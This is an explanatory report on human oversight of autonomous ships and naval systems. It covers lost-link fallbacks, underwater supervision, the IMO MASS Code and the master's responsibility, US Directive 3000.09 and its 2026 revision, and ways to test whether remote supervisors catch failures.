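Capacity can still fall, so the owner also has to decide which data to send first. Override commands and alarms are the obvious first choice, then the list of tracked ships. A list of twenty ships takes less than a kilobyte, while even a modest video stream takes about 250 kilobytes per second. On a weak link, the supervisor may therefore see the software's conclusions but not the video needed to check them, even though the link indicator is still green.

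It makes more sense to define a lost link by what the supervisor can no longer do. IMO expects separate connectivity requirements for each part of the voyage and each mode. In mid-ocean, a position report every ten minutes might be enough. Near the coast, where the owner wants a person to approve each manoeuvre, the supervisor needs live pictures and a link with little delay.

The vessel also needs a timer to determine when the link is lost. If the limit is ten seconds, the vessel will enter a fallback state every time the signal drops briefly. If the limit is ten minutes, it can travel 1.7 nautical miles at ten knots without supervision. A designer can use two timers, so that the software stops treating silence as the supervisor's agreement after a few seconds and abandons the voyage plan after several minutes.

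Reconnecting has its own dangers. A command to turn to port, sent just before the link failed, could cause a collision if it arrives ten minutes late, so every command should carry an expiry time. The supervisor also has to regain situation awareness before the vessel resumes its voyage.

IMO expects the owner to be able to disconnect a vessel from its remote operations centre if an intruder has broken into the centre, even if the link still works. The vessel then enters a fallback state until it has secure contact again, unless another location can take control.

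### Where each fallback is unsafe

No fallback is safe everywhere, as a comparison of the main options shows.

| Fallback | Where it works well | Where it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and drift | Open water with few ships and little wind | A traffic lane, or close to shore |
| Hold position by engine or anchor | A quiet area with room to wait | A narrow channel; for an anchor, deep water or a seabed with cables |
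| Continue | A short gap in radio coverage, with clear water ahead | The approach to a harbour, or worsening weather |
| Return | A route back into good coverage | A one-way lane, or a storm the vessel has just left |
| Hand control to another station | A failure at the first control centre | Anywhere, if two stations both believe they are in control |

Stopping suits a factory robot better than a vessel, because other ships keep moving around a stopped vessel. In half-mile visibility, a crew approaching at 15 knots and relying on sight would have two minutes to avoid it. A one-knot current would also carry the stopped vessel 12 miles overnight. Anchoring prevents this drift in shallow water, and the IMO expects the anchor to work autonomously or by remote command during fallback states.

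Continuing makes sense if the vessel will soon regain coverage. But the route eventually reaches a harbour entrance, where this owner requires consent, so the instruction to continue must specify an end point. Returning makes sense if the vessel has sailed out of range, but it won't restore the link if the antenna has broken. In a one-way traffic lane, turning back also puts the vessel in the path of the ships behind it.

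Of these options, only handing control to another station restores human oversight. IMO expects safeguards to prevent two locations from controlling the vessel at once, and a clear indication on board and ashore of which one has control. Handover doesn't help if the fault is in the vessel's own antenna, because then no station can reach the vessel.

A broken antenna, a satellite fault and a fire at the control centre all cut the link, and the vessel's software often cannot identify the cause. It can still estimate the vessel's position, so the owner can tie each fallback to a place. For example, a vessel in a traffic lane could leave by the next exit at reduced speed and then hold position, while one in open water could hold position immediately. After 12 hours, either could head for a waiting area within range of a shore radio. Engineers can simulate a lost link on every leg of the route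 before departure.

After losing its link, the vessel still has to avoid other ships under any fallback, and nobody can approve its turns. If the owner required human approval near the coast because the software was weakest there, the vessel must now navigate those same waters without it. It is often best to keep the vessel away from places where it would be unsafe without a supervisor, unless the link is very dependable.

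### Out of reach under water

Underwater vehicles normally work with poor communication. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message takes ten seconds to cover 15 kilometres, and a question and its answer take twenty. If the supervisor needs another 45 seconds to notice the question, understand it and decide, a vehicle moving at two metres a second will travel 130 metres before the answer arrives. A supervisor could still approve a change of survey area with that delay, but could not help the vehicle avoid a rock 100 metres ahead.

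The low data rate limits oversight even more. Suppose an acoustic modem, which sends data as sound, carries 1,000 bits a second. One second of hydrophone recording, with 32,000 samples of 16 bits each, would take eight and a half minutes to send, whereas the label "cargo ship, 84%" would take a fraction of a second. If the sonar aid were on such a vehicle, its operator would get the label without the sound needed to check it. A short message could also hold a few measurements, such as the blade rate, but these would come from the same software as the label.

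Even the acoustic link is unreliable, because layers of water at different temperatures bend sound and can leave a vehicle in a zone that the signal hardly reaches. The vehicle can surface to use radio, but that interrupts its work and may bring it up in front of a ship. Surfacing is a good fallback in an empty sea, but it is dangerous beneath a traffic lane and impossible under ice.

People also cannot always move closer to the vehicles they supervise. *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that the US Navy used underwater vehicles to clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 to avoid exposing its minehunting ships and their crews to Iranian attack. The distance kept people safe but weakened supervision.

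### Limits beforehand, review afterwards

When nobody can supervise a mission live, people have to oversee it by setting limits before launch and reviewing the records afterwards. Before launch they approve a rule instead of an individual action, and the rule has to be narrow enough for them to foresee what it will allow. For a vehicle surveying the seabed, a useful permission might be:

- The vehicle may leave its survey line to photograph an object.
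- It may do so three times, for at most 20 minutes each.
- It must stay within the survey area and keep at least 40% of its battery.
- If it cannot establish that all these conditions hold, it stays on its line and records the object's position.

A permission is only as reliable as the measurements it depends on. A pressure sensor measures depth well. Position is harder to measure because satellite positioning does not work under water, so the vehicle has to estimate its position from its speed and heading. If the error grows by 0.5% of the distance travelled, the vehicle could be 100 metres off after 20 kilometres, and a boundary around a pipeline would need a margin of more than 100 metres. Identification of ship type is even less reliable. A classifier that mislabels one new ship in three should not trigger anything harmful, though it could reasonably trigger a longer recording. Weapons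 are subject to separate rules on the use of force.

Permissions also go out of date. A survey area that was empty at dawn may be full of fishing boats by noon, and without a link the person who approved the mission cannot tell the vehicle. Expiry times limit this problem but leave some work unfinished. The vehicle also needs a default for conditions that nobody listed. For a survey, it would usually keep clear of everything, record what it can and go to an agreed recovery point.

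Reviewers need records to reconstruct what happened. For ships, the IMO expects logs to cover automated decisions as well as remote operation, and owners to keep them for at least 30 days. On a two-month voyage, a system that kept only 30 days of logs would overwrite the first month's before the vessel returned. Owners would do better to keep the logs until someone has reviewed them.

The logs should include raw recordings, because software makes no entry for a contact it misses. One hydrophone at the sampling rate above produces about 5.5 gigabytes a day, which the vehicle can easily store but could never send. Reviewers can look for missed contacts, near-breaches of the limits and each use of a permission, then tighten or relax the rules for the next mission. Review cannot undo harm, so it is a reasonable substitute for live supervision only where mistakes are minor or reversible.

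### An uncrewed escort for an aircraft carrier

The US Navy now faces these problems on an operational deployment. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao announced that the carrier Theodore Roosevelt's strike group had deployed on 8 October 2026 with a medium-sized uncrewed surface vessel, the first carrier group to do so. *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Navy would not identify the vessel. But its builder, Leidos, had said in September that a vessel called Seahawk was operating with the group, according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026).

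Seahawk has three hulls and displaces 145 tons, and its engineers designed the machinery to run for months without a crew or maintenance. Leidos says it can follow the collision regulations, steer around "keep-out zones", switch to another communications path if the main one fails and follow a route without satellite positioning. A similar vessel, Sea Hunter, sailed more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Hawaii to California, according to ON&T's *Sea Hunter and Seahawk Hit Milestones at RIMPAC*. The voyage is useful evidence of endurance, but it would be more informative about oversight with a record of how often people intervened and how the vessel behaved when the link failed.

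The Navy has said that its later vessels must operate autonomously by day and night, stay inside or outside prescribed zones and carry out predefined behaviours, as TWZ's *Navy’s Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again* reports. They must also be able to stop all radio emissions on command and keep operating with sensors that transmit nothing, since an enemy can locate a ship by its transmissions. A naval commander may therefore order the silence that a merchant ship's owner would treat as a fault. The MASS Code excludes warships, but in its terms the Navy wants a vessel whose operational envelope includes operating without a link.

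In an earlier request, the Navy asked for vessels that could avoid collisions in low visibility and under radio silence, and continue their mission after losing the control link, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Solicitation Calls for Scalable USVs Ready for Mass Production in 18 Months*. Fog and radio silence are especially difficult together because, with its radar off and its cameras nearly useless, a vessel might detect only ships that broadcast or make enough noise. A small sailing boat may do neither, so the commander has to decide before the link goes silent whether the vessel may switch its radar on to avoid a collision.

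A vessel in trouble may have nobody on board to help. Captain Garrett Miller, who commands the Navy's Surface Development Group One, said in Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Wants Navy Drone Ships Built With No Crew Option*, "We definitely want unmanned. Period." The Navy has since cancelled the programme he was discussing and now buys from companies that demonstrate working vessels at sea. Trevithick (2026) reports plans for ten vessels from each of three companies in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships*.

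Gassler and Trinque (2026), in *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, told a Senate subcommittee that these vessels could be put at more risk than crewed ships. That is reasonable for the vessel, but people on a fishing boat nearby have not agreed to the extra risk. They also said that crewed ships would assure command and control of the uncrewed ones in the hardest combat conditions. This makes the crewed ship a possible point of failure, an issue Shephard raised in November 2026 in *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*

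The Navy was still working out its command structure before the deployment. In February its senior officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, said he was not ready to release a strategy for uncrewed systems, according to Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*. A draft defence bill would require the Navy to confirm that it has a concept of operations before it accepts such a vessel. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, expects the deployment to show how reliably the group can communicate with Seahawk and how far away the vessel should sail.

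If the controlling ship sinks, another ship or a shore station could take over, or the uncrewed vessel could continue within preset limits. But jamming and sinking both cut off communication, so it is hard to know whether the ship has sunk. If a replacement takes over while the original ship can still get orders through, the vessel may receive contradictory commands.

One remedy is to have the controlling ship's authority over the vessel expire unless the ship renews it, say every 30 minutes. If no renewal arrives, the vessel accepts orders from the next ship on a list that the commander fixed before departure. The former controller must also stop sending orders until it has regained authority. This can leave the vessel without a controller for half an hour, and for much longer under radio silence, when renewals have to be less frequent.

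Holding position would be a poor fallback during that gap. A group moving at 20 knots would be 40 nautical miles away after two hours, probably beyond direct radio range, and Seahawk is slower than the carrier. Agreed meeting points and times would give the vessel a better chance of finding the group again. Until another ship takes command, the vessel could be allowed only to avoid collisions, record what it detects and head for the next meeting point.

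## Assigning authority and responsibility

A list of successors settles which ship may give orders to an uncrewed escort, but not who answers for a collision or who may decide that a faint sonar contact is a target. For merchant ships, IMO makes one person, the master, responsible, however much the software does. Navies have no common code of this kind, and their hardest decisions concern force more than navigation. In peace or war, it is fair to hold a person responsible for a result only if they had enough information, enough time and working controls to change it.

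### A voluntary code until 2032

IMO (2026) announced that its Maritime Safety Committee had adopted the MASS Code in May 2026. The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary for now, so each flag state can decide whether to use it. It applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and only where the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. IMO also invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to ships of less than 500 gross tonnage, which include most small survey craft.

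The committee planned to re-establish a working group on autonomous ships at its December 2026 session to design an "experience-building phase", a period of learning from ships that use the voluntary Code. IMO intends to develop the binding version in 2028 and expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030, with it taking effect on 1 January 2032. An earlier timetable had the binding version in force by 2028, so these dates could slip too.

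The Code's voluntary status matters more for supervision than for navigation. The collision regulations and SOLAS already bind autonomous ships, and IMO gives them no privilege over conventional ones. An uncrewed vessel that fails to give way therefore breaks a binding rule even if its flag state ignores the Code. But for now, the flag state largely decides how closely a person must supervise the vessel.

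The industry seems to be heading the same way as the regulators. *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026) describes a shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards a range of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operations. Kei is a vice president at ABS, a company that checks ships against technical standards.

### What operators and the master must be able to do

IMO expects everyone responsible for managing an autonomous ship's operations, on board or ashore, to be able to understand the system, supervise it and override it.

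Software designers have a matching duty to give operators accurate, timely and unambiguous information, let them check the system's performance at any time, and let them take control quickly enough to minimise risk. If a supervisor misreads a cluttered screen, an investigator can therefore ask whether both the designer and the supervisor met their respective duties.

IMO decided that a human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation. It had little choice, because the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea already requires every ship to be in the charge of a qualified master. IMO had more freedom over where the master works, and it allows the master to be on board or in a remote operations centre. If there are crew or other persons on board, the master should also be on board.

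In this last rule, "persons" would seem to include a technician who boards at sea to repair the radar and, read literally, survivors the vessel has pulled from the water. A vessel with its master ashore would then depart from the Code by rescuing someone. A flag state would presumably make an exception, but the binding version would be better if it included one.

Several masters may take charge in turn during one voyage, though only one at a time. The master of an ordinary ship stays aboard and usually answers for the whole passage, but a master ashore can go home at the end of a shift. With three eight-hour shifts a day, a 20-day crossing would involve 59 changes of master. IMO expects each new master to have enough time to establish situation awareness before accepting responsibility, which is hard if the sensors detect a crossing ship two minutes before the shift ends. Authority over the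 encounter would then pass from a master who understands it to one who does not yet. A centre can avoid this by forbidding handovers during an encounter and by having the new master accept control explicitly, so that the log shows the minute responsibility passed.

As part of approving the voyage plan, the master verifies that it is correct, and any change needs new approval. The approval covers the route rather than each manoeuvre, so a turn to avoid another ship needs no new approval if the vessel stays within the plan's preset limits of deviation. If conditions call for leaving the plan, the system should alert the master.

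A master who cannot reach the vessel cannot approve a new route, so alternative routes and waiting areas need to be in the plan before departure. A master who takes over at a shift change during the voyage inherits a plan that another master approved before the vessel sailed. IMO asks for fresh approval only when the plan changes, but a careful master would check the remaining legs before accepting responsibility for them.

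IMO expects a simple, immediate and independent override. This override should be available wherever people can control navigation. Independence matters most when the navigation computer freezes, because an override command sent through that computer would fail like any other command.

### "Autonomous", yet always ready to take over

The IMO defines autonomous equipment as equipment that can, under specified conditions, determine control actions without human intervention. It also says that the responsible crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from such equipment. Friedman objects that these provisions conflict.

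The definitions of autonomy and human oversight don't conflict. Autonomy describes how a machine arrives at an action, and oversight describes a person's readiness to intervene. An airliner's autopilot holds altitude without help while two pilots sit at the controls. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish the ability to do a job from the freedom to do it unsupervised, and a vessel can have the ability without the freedom.

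In practice, the objection is harder to dismiss. IMO sets a very demanding standard when it says operators should be able to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". In the earlier example of a small boat detected one mile away, the supervisor has 90 seconds but needs 110 if busy with another vessel. Nobody ashore can take over a swerve that must begin within two seconds, or take over at all while the link is down. IMO foresees at least the lost link, because it expects a ship that loses communication after a security incident to enter a fallback state by itself. The requirement that operators can "always" take over therefore cannot mean that they can do so at every moment.

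The sentence can be read more charitably in context. Its paragraph is about how to allocate functions between people and software, and it follows the premise that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations. It could therefore be an instruction to designers to give software only functions that someone has the skill, information and equipment to resume. That would not guarantee that someone can resume every function within seconds. The neighbouring provisions support this reading, because they call for operators to verify decisions "as appropriate" and for masters to have the means to intervene "when necessary".

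This reading makes the Code consistent, but it weakens the sentence that would otherwise stop an owner from putting someone in charge of an encounter they cannot influence. Under the literal reading, an operator who must always be prepared to take over one vessel can hardly be busy with another, so much of the saving from remote supervision disappears. IMO could resolve this in the binding version by replacing "always" with a takeover time for each function and requiring a preset response wherever no person could meet that time.

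### Responsibility without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

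A remote supervisor could easily be blamed for a collision they didn't have enough time to prevent. Suppose the vessel hits the small boat while the supervisor is handling another vessel. The log shows that the alert reached the supervisor's console almost 90 seconds before the last moment to act, and that no command came back. This looks like negligence, even though other people had made most of the decisions that led to the collision.

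| Decision | Who controlled it | What an investigator could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Fit sensors that detect small boats at only one mile | Owner and designer | Detection trials with small boats |
| Give one supervisor several vessels | Manager of the remote operations centre | Timed takeovers with two vessels needing help |
| Send the vessel through waters with small boats | Master who approved the voyage plan | The plan, and the traffic information behind it |
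| Accept the whole arrangement | Flag state | The risk assessment |
| Send no command in 90 seconds | Supervisor | A record of what was on each screen, and when |

The supervisor's conduct is probably the best-documented row of the table because the software logs it automatically. Evidence for the other rows is in design files, staffing plans and emails, which an investigator has to know to ask for.

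The Code includes some protection for remote operators. IMO says that they should receive only tasks they can carry out safely and effectively from the centre. The company should document how it divides tasks with the centre and the ship. Organisations that develop, deploy or operate the software should have mechanisms to ensure accountability, and auditors should be able to trace the software to those organisations. Remote operators should take part in realistic tests before certification, which gives them a chance to object to an arrangement that leaves them too little time. An owner who followed these provisions would not have given the supervisor a second vessel while the first was near small boats.

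Defenders of the master's role can also point out that the master of an ordinary ship has long been answerable for what happens off watch. The master may answer for a collision that happens while they are asleep, because command includes choosing the watch, training it and giving it standing orders. This is a good argument for having a responsible master, but the comparison is incomplete. The sleeping master has an officer on the bridge who holds a certificate, can explain what happened and can refuse a foolish order. Software can produce a log, but it can do none of these things. Unless the owner or the manufacturer takes on the officer's share of responsibility, the master carries that as well.

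It is fairest to hold masters responsible for what they could have refused. The IMO asks companies to preserve the master's "overriding authority", a long-standing principle that managers may not overrule the master on safety. For a master ashore, this authority ought to include refusing to let the vessel sail, slowing it down even if it arrives late, and declining an extra vessel in the middle of a watch. If a shift manager can assign that vessel over the master's objection, the master is left responsible without the authority to refuse.

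The Code has no chapter on who pays for damage. Courts will have to settle that under national laws and treaties, most of which were written with crewed ships in mind.

### Warships and Directive 3000.09

The MASS Code excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service, so navies set their own rules. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". That could mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance.

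The best-known military rule is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Its central requirement is that a weapon's design allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sorts weapons by what they can do after someone activates them.

| Class | What the weapon does once active | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
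| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets that an operator has selected | Consent |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets, but the operator can stop it | Veto, though not necessarily with a countdown |
| Other autonomous weapons | Selects and engages targets without further input | Full delegation |

Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a human to approve every shot, though people often take "human judgment" to mean that. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on the Pentagon's defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise the engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, calls this reading of the 2012 version "simply wrong".

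Most autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, review each weapon. They check, for example, that it will complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and that it will otherwise stop or request the operator's input. A substantial change in the weapon's software, targets or surroundings requires a new review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the process in cases of urgent military need.

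People therefore exercise much of their judgement before the weapon is in use, as they do when they set an underwater vehicle's permissions before launch.

The word "appropriate" lets one policy cover both a gun that shoots down missiles and a torpedo that hunts submarines. It also makes violations hard to prove, because an assessor has no standard for showing that a level of judgement is inappropriate. The classes also depend on users' intentions. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that its users *intend* to engage only selected targets, so the same hardware could change class when its instructions change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse the terms, which at worst can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons.

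The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so an unarmed, uncrewed naval vessel falls outside both the directive and the MASS Code. The collision regulations still apply, but the navy that owns the vessel decides how closely to supervise its navigation.

### Revisions in 2026

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 may be replaced or may already have been, so it is worth checking for a newer version. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle.

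The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is a switch rather than a gate, because a person can correct a system without having approved what it did. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies while revising the policy on such a "compressed" timetable.

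The White House also ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system on which the armed forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The order followed a dispute with Anthropic, an AI company. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the company rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then took coercive action against it. A commander has good reason not to want a weapon that its supplier can stop during a battle. But a supplier's restrictions are also a check from outside the chain of command, and without them the organisation that uses the weapon sets nearly all the limits on it, subject to the law.

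Congress could set some of those limits itself. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would give "appropriate levels of human judgment" more definite content. The Arms Control Association says that systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end the operation;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
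- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The draft would also create a store of reports on failures and near misses, and would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee still supports autonomy, and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

This list improves on the word "appropriate" because an assessor can test whether a stop command works or a record exists. It would be hardest to apply to a vessel under radio silence, which cannot send monitoring data or receive a stop command. The nearest substitute there is an authorisation that expires automatically. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the whole bill on 8 December 2026. Negotiators can change or drop provisions at that stage, so the June draft is evidence of what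 the committee wanted but may not become law.

### One sonar contact, three authorisations

Suppose a warship's sonar aid flags a faint contact as a possible hostile submarine. Someone has to decide whether to report it as one, whether to track it and whether to attack it. Each decision needs its own authorisation, even as the contact's identity becomes more certain, because a mistake has different consequences in each.

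The earlier rule for setting an alert threshold shows how large the difference is. For each action, it gives the minimum probability that the contact is hostile at which acting is worthwhile. The cost ratios below are assumptions, and a commander might choose others.

| Decision | Cost of acting wrongly, compared with failing to act | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the contact for checking | One fiftieth | 2% |
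| Track it | One tenth | 9% |
| Attack it | 100 times | 99% |

In the earlier worked example, about 31% of the reports operators passed on were correct, which is enough to justify tracking. If each report also authorised an attack, about two in three attacks would be on harmless vessels.

Raising the probability that a contact is hostile from 31% to 99% takes new evidence that is more than 200 times as likely to come from a hostile vessel as from a harmless one. Running the same classifier on the same recording again cannot supply that evidence. A second officer who sees only the label cannot supply it either, because that officer would approve the first judgement without adding to it. Each authorisation needs its own evidence, such as a reading from a different sensor, the contact's behaviour over an hour or intelligence about which submarines are at sea.

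Knowing the contact's identity for certain would not be enough to justify an attack. A correctly identified warship may belong to a neutral country. Whether an attack is lawful depends on the law of armed conflict and on the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a force may fire. A sonar classifier has no information about either.

Different people can authorise labelling a contact, tracking it and using force against it. The sonar operator decides on the label. The officer in command decides whether to track, because active sonar reveals the searching ship's position and following a foreign vessel closely may provoke it. Only a commander with authority under the rules of engagement can approve force. Approval should lapse if the ship loses the contact, because a sound that reappears after ten minutes in busy water may come from another vessel, which the approval did not cover.

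The Department of Defense makes a similar separation. A weapon system counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the target, even if software finds, tracks and identifies potential targets, brings them to the operator's attention, chooses the moment to fire and guides the weapon. The operator can select a particular flotilla but not a general type of vessel. An instruction to attack anything the classifier labels as a certain type of submarine would therefore make the weapon autonomous, and the weapon would normally need senior review. The department's directive does not cover mines, although navies have long used some that explode in response to a ship's noise.

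### When force can wait for a person

The case for letting machines act faster is strongest in defence. If four missiles appear 25 kilometres from a ship, flying at 300 metres a second, they will arrive in about 83 seconds. If a person takes 20 seconds to approve each interception, the last approval comes when the missiles are about one kilometre away. The Department of Defense exempts some weapons from senior review for this reason. They include operator-supervised systems that protect crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one at a time, and similar systems that protect uncrewed vessels.

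Supporters of faster action also point to jamming. If a vessel may never fire without approval, an enemy can stop it from firing by cutting the communications link. People also make terrible mistakes. Ramos (2026) acknowledges this in the title of *We Shot the Wrong People*, even though the article makes a case for human judgement. It opens with a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Exhaustion and fear are reasons to want a machine's help, but they are not evidence that the machine can identify the right targets.

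Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports from a September 2026 hearing in Washington that those who want a person to approve each attack worry that speed removes the chance to notice an error. A fault in a classifier can also cause every vessel that carries it to mistake a trawler for a submarine within the same hour, whereas one tired operator may make that mistake once. An enemy who learns which sounds the classifier uses to identify targets could imitate them with a decoy or broadcast them near a harmless ship.

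The argument from speed is convincing when an attacker forces a quick response, but much weaker for the sonar contact. A submarine moving at ten knots covers about three kilometres in ten minutes, so a commander who is hunting it can usually wait for better evidence, and losing the contact is usually less harmful than sinking the wrong vessel. If the submarine fires a torpedo, the ship's defences may have to act against it at once, but that does not automatically authorise an attack on the nearest contact.

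A navy can let software intercept incoming weapons within limits of time, area and target that a commander has approved beforehand, and require a person's consent to attack anything else. Requiring consent is useful only if the person can realistically refuse. A commander who sees "hostile submarine, 84%", has twenty seconds to answer and expects to be blamed for hesitating will nearly always approve the attack. The commander needs the underlying evidence, enough time to question it and a superior who accepts that some correct refusals will look like missed opportunities.

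## Testing whether the oversight works

A supervisor with enough authority, evidence and time to intervene may still fail to notice that anything is wrong. On 10 August 2024, a 45-foot motorboat ran over an uncrewed research vessel on Lake Erie while a remote pilot was monitoring the vessel from shore. The vessel was holding its position automatically and could not assess nearby traffic, so a pilot who relied on alarms would probably have had no warning. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found the pilot's monitoring passive and insufficient for the conditions.

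To show that a remote pilot would catch a failure, the system's owner has to identify what could fail, cause those failures in trials and count how often the pilot catches them. Listing the pilot as a safeguard shows only that someone has been given the job.

### Analysing the person and the machine together

IMO expects a risk assessment before a ship is approved, and two of the methods it refers to treat people and software as parts of one system. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the first, STPA (system-theoretic process analysis). Analysts start by naming the losses to prevent, such as a collision, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. For a vessel supervised from shore, the diagram shows the supervisor sending commands to the navigation software, the software moving the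 rudder, and radar pictures, camera pictures and status messages returning to the supervisor.

For each command in the diagram, the analysts ask how it could cause harm. The supervisor's override could do so in four ways:

- The supervisor does not use it when the software has missed a fishing boat.
- The supervisor uses it to cancel a correct turn.
- It arrives too late, when the vessel is halfway through a turn.
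- The supervisor hands control back too soon, before the other ship is clear.

The last step is to look for possible causes of each. The fishing boat may be missing from the chart, the screen may show the wrong mode, or the supervisor may be looking at another vessel. Each cause suggests a failure that testers can stage in a trial.

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned the second method, the Risk-Based Assessment Tool, specifically for autonomous ships. Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues set out its 19 steps in *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (2024). Analysts describe who or what performs each function, how it could become unsafe and how bad the worst outcome would be. They then list up to four safeguards that could stop the failure from becoming an accident, and remove any they cannot rely on. The risk level depends on the vessel's exposure to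 the danger, the severity of the outcome and the number of effective safeguards left.

RBAT strictly limits the credit given for a supervisor. It distinguishes active supervision, in which a person watches continuously, from passive supervision, in which a person is available to respond to an alarm. One person can take part in several safeguards, but RBAT counts that person at most once for each independent way to detect the problem.

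Suppose the navigation software does not react to a boat ahead, and the owner lists three safeguards: a separate radar-based system can stop the vessel, the supervisor can stop it on hearing that system's alarm, and the supervisor can spot the boat on camera. The first two depend on the same radar detection, so they count as one. There are therefore two safeguards under active supervision but only one under passive supervision, because a passive supervisor is not watching the camera. If the boat is a kayak that the radar misses, one safeguard remains under active supervision and none under passive supervision.

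EMSA considers it a strength that RBAT does not need failure-rate estimates, which are hard to get for a new kind of ship. The weakness is that a safeguard qualifies when the analysts feel confident in it. An analysis that counts the supervisor as a safeguard therefore includes an untested claim about what a person will do. IMO expects the owner to verify by testing that the safeguards in the risk assessment work.

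### Planting failures in a simulator

In a planted-failure trial, testers make something go wrong without telling the supervisor what or when. For the vessel, they might delete a fishing boat from the software's tracks but leave it in the camera feed, freeze a radar track, or make the screen show the wrong mode. For the sonar aid, they might play a recording of a known tanker with the label "cargo ship".

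Testers should also run each scenario with nobody at the console. If the vessel avoids the boat anyway, a supervisor who intervenes has not prevented a collision. Failures should be much rarer than in the air traffic experiment, so that supervisors don't expect them. Planting one failure in some four-hour watches and none in others is closer to the real job.

Four measures cover most of what an assessor needs.

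| Measure | How to calculate it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors noticed | Errors the supervisor reports or acts on, divided by all planted errors | Mixing errors that set off an alarm with silent ones |
| Time to correct action | From the start of the failure to the command that resolves it | Starting the clock at the alarm, or leaving out people who never acted |
| Wrong overrides | Correct machine decisions that the supervisor stopped, divided by all correct decisions | Testing only cases in which the machine is wrong |
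| Awareness after handover | Correct answers to questions about the situation | Asking supervisors how well informed they feel |

The first two measures can differ considerably. If supervisors notice 36 of 40 planted failures but correct only 28 before the last safe moment, they noticed 90% of the failures, but the oversight worked for only 70%. An average response time can hide this because it leaves out the four failures that got no response.

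To measure a supervisor's awareness, testers pause the simulation shortly after a handover, blank the screens and ask where the nearest ship is, where it will be in five minutes, which mode the vessel is in and who has control. They check the answers against the simulator's record. By asking at 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes after the handover in different runs, they find out how long a supervisor needs to catch up, which is one of the figures in the time budget for taking over.

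### Why override counts mislead

Owners can easily count overrides because the software logs them, but they can learn very little from the count alone. Three remote operations centres might each record ten overrides in 1,000 turns and still differ in how well they supervise their vessels.

| Centre | Wrong turns by the software | Wrong turns stopped | Right turns stopped | Wrong turns carried out |
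|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Centre A has good software and good supervision. Centre B has poor software and supervisors who miss nine errors in ten, and the supervisors at centre C do only harm. A falling number of overrides is just as ambiguous, because the software may have improved or the supervisors may have stopped checking. Telling the difference requires reviewing a random sample of the turns that nobody overrode.

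### The errors that remain

The number of errors left after supervision depends on how often the machine is wrong and how often the person misses it:

remaining errors = machine's error rate × (1 − share the supervisor catches)

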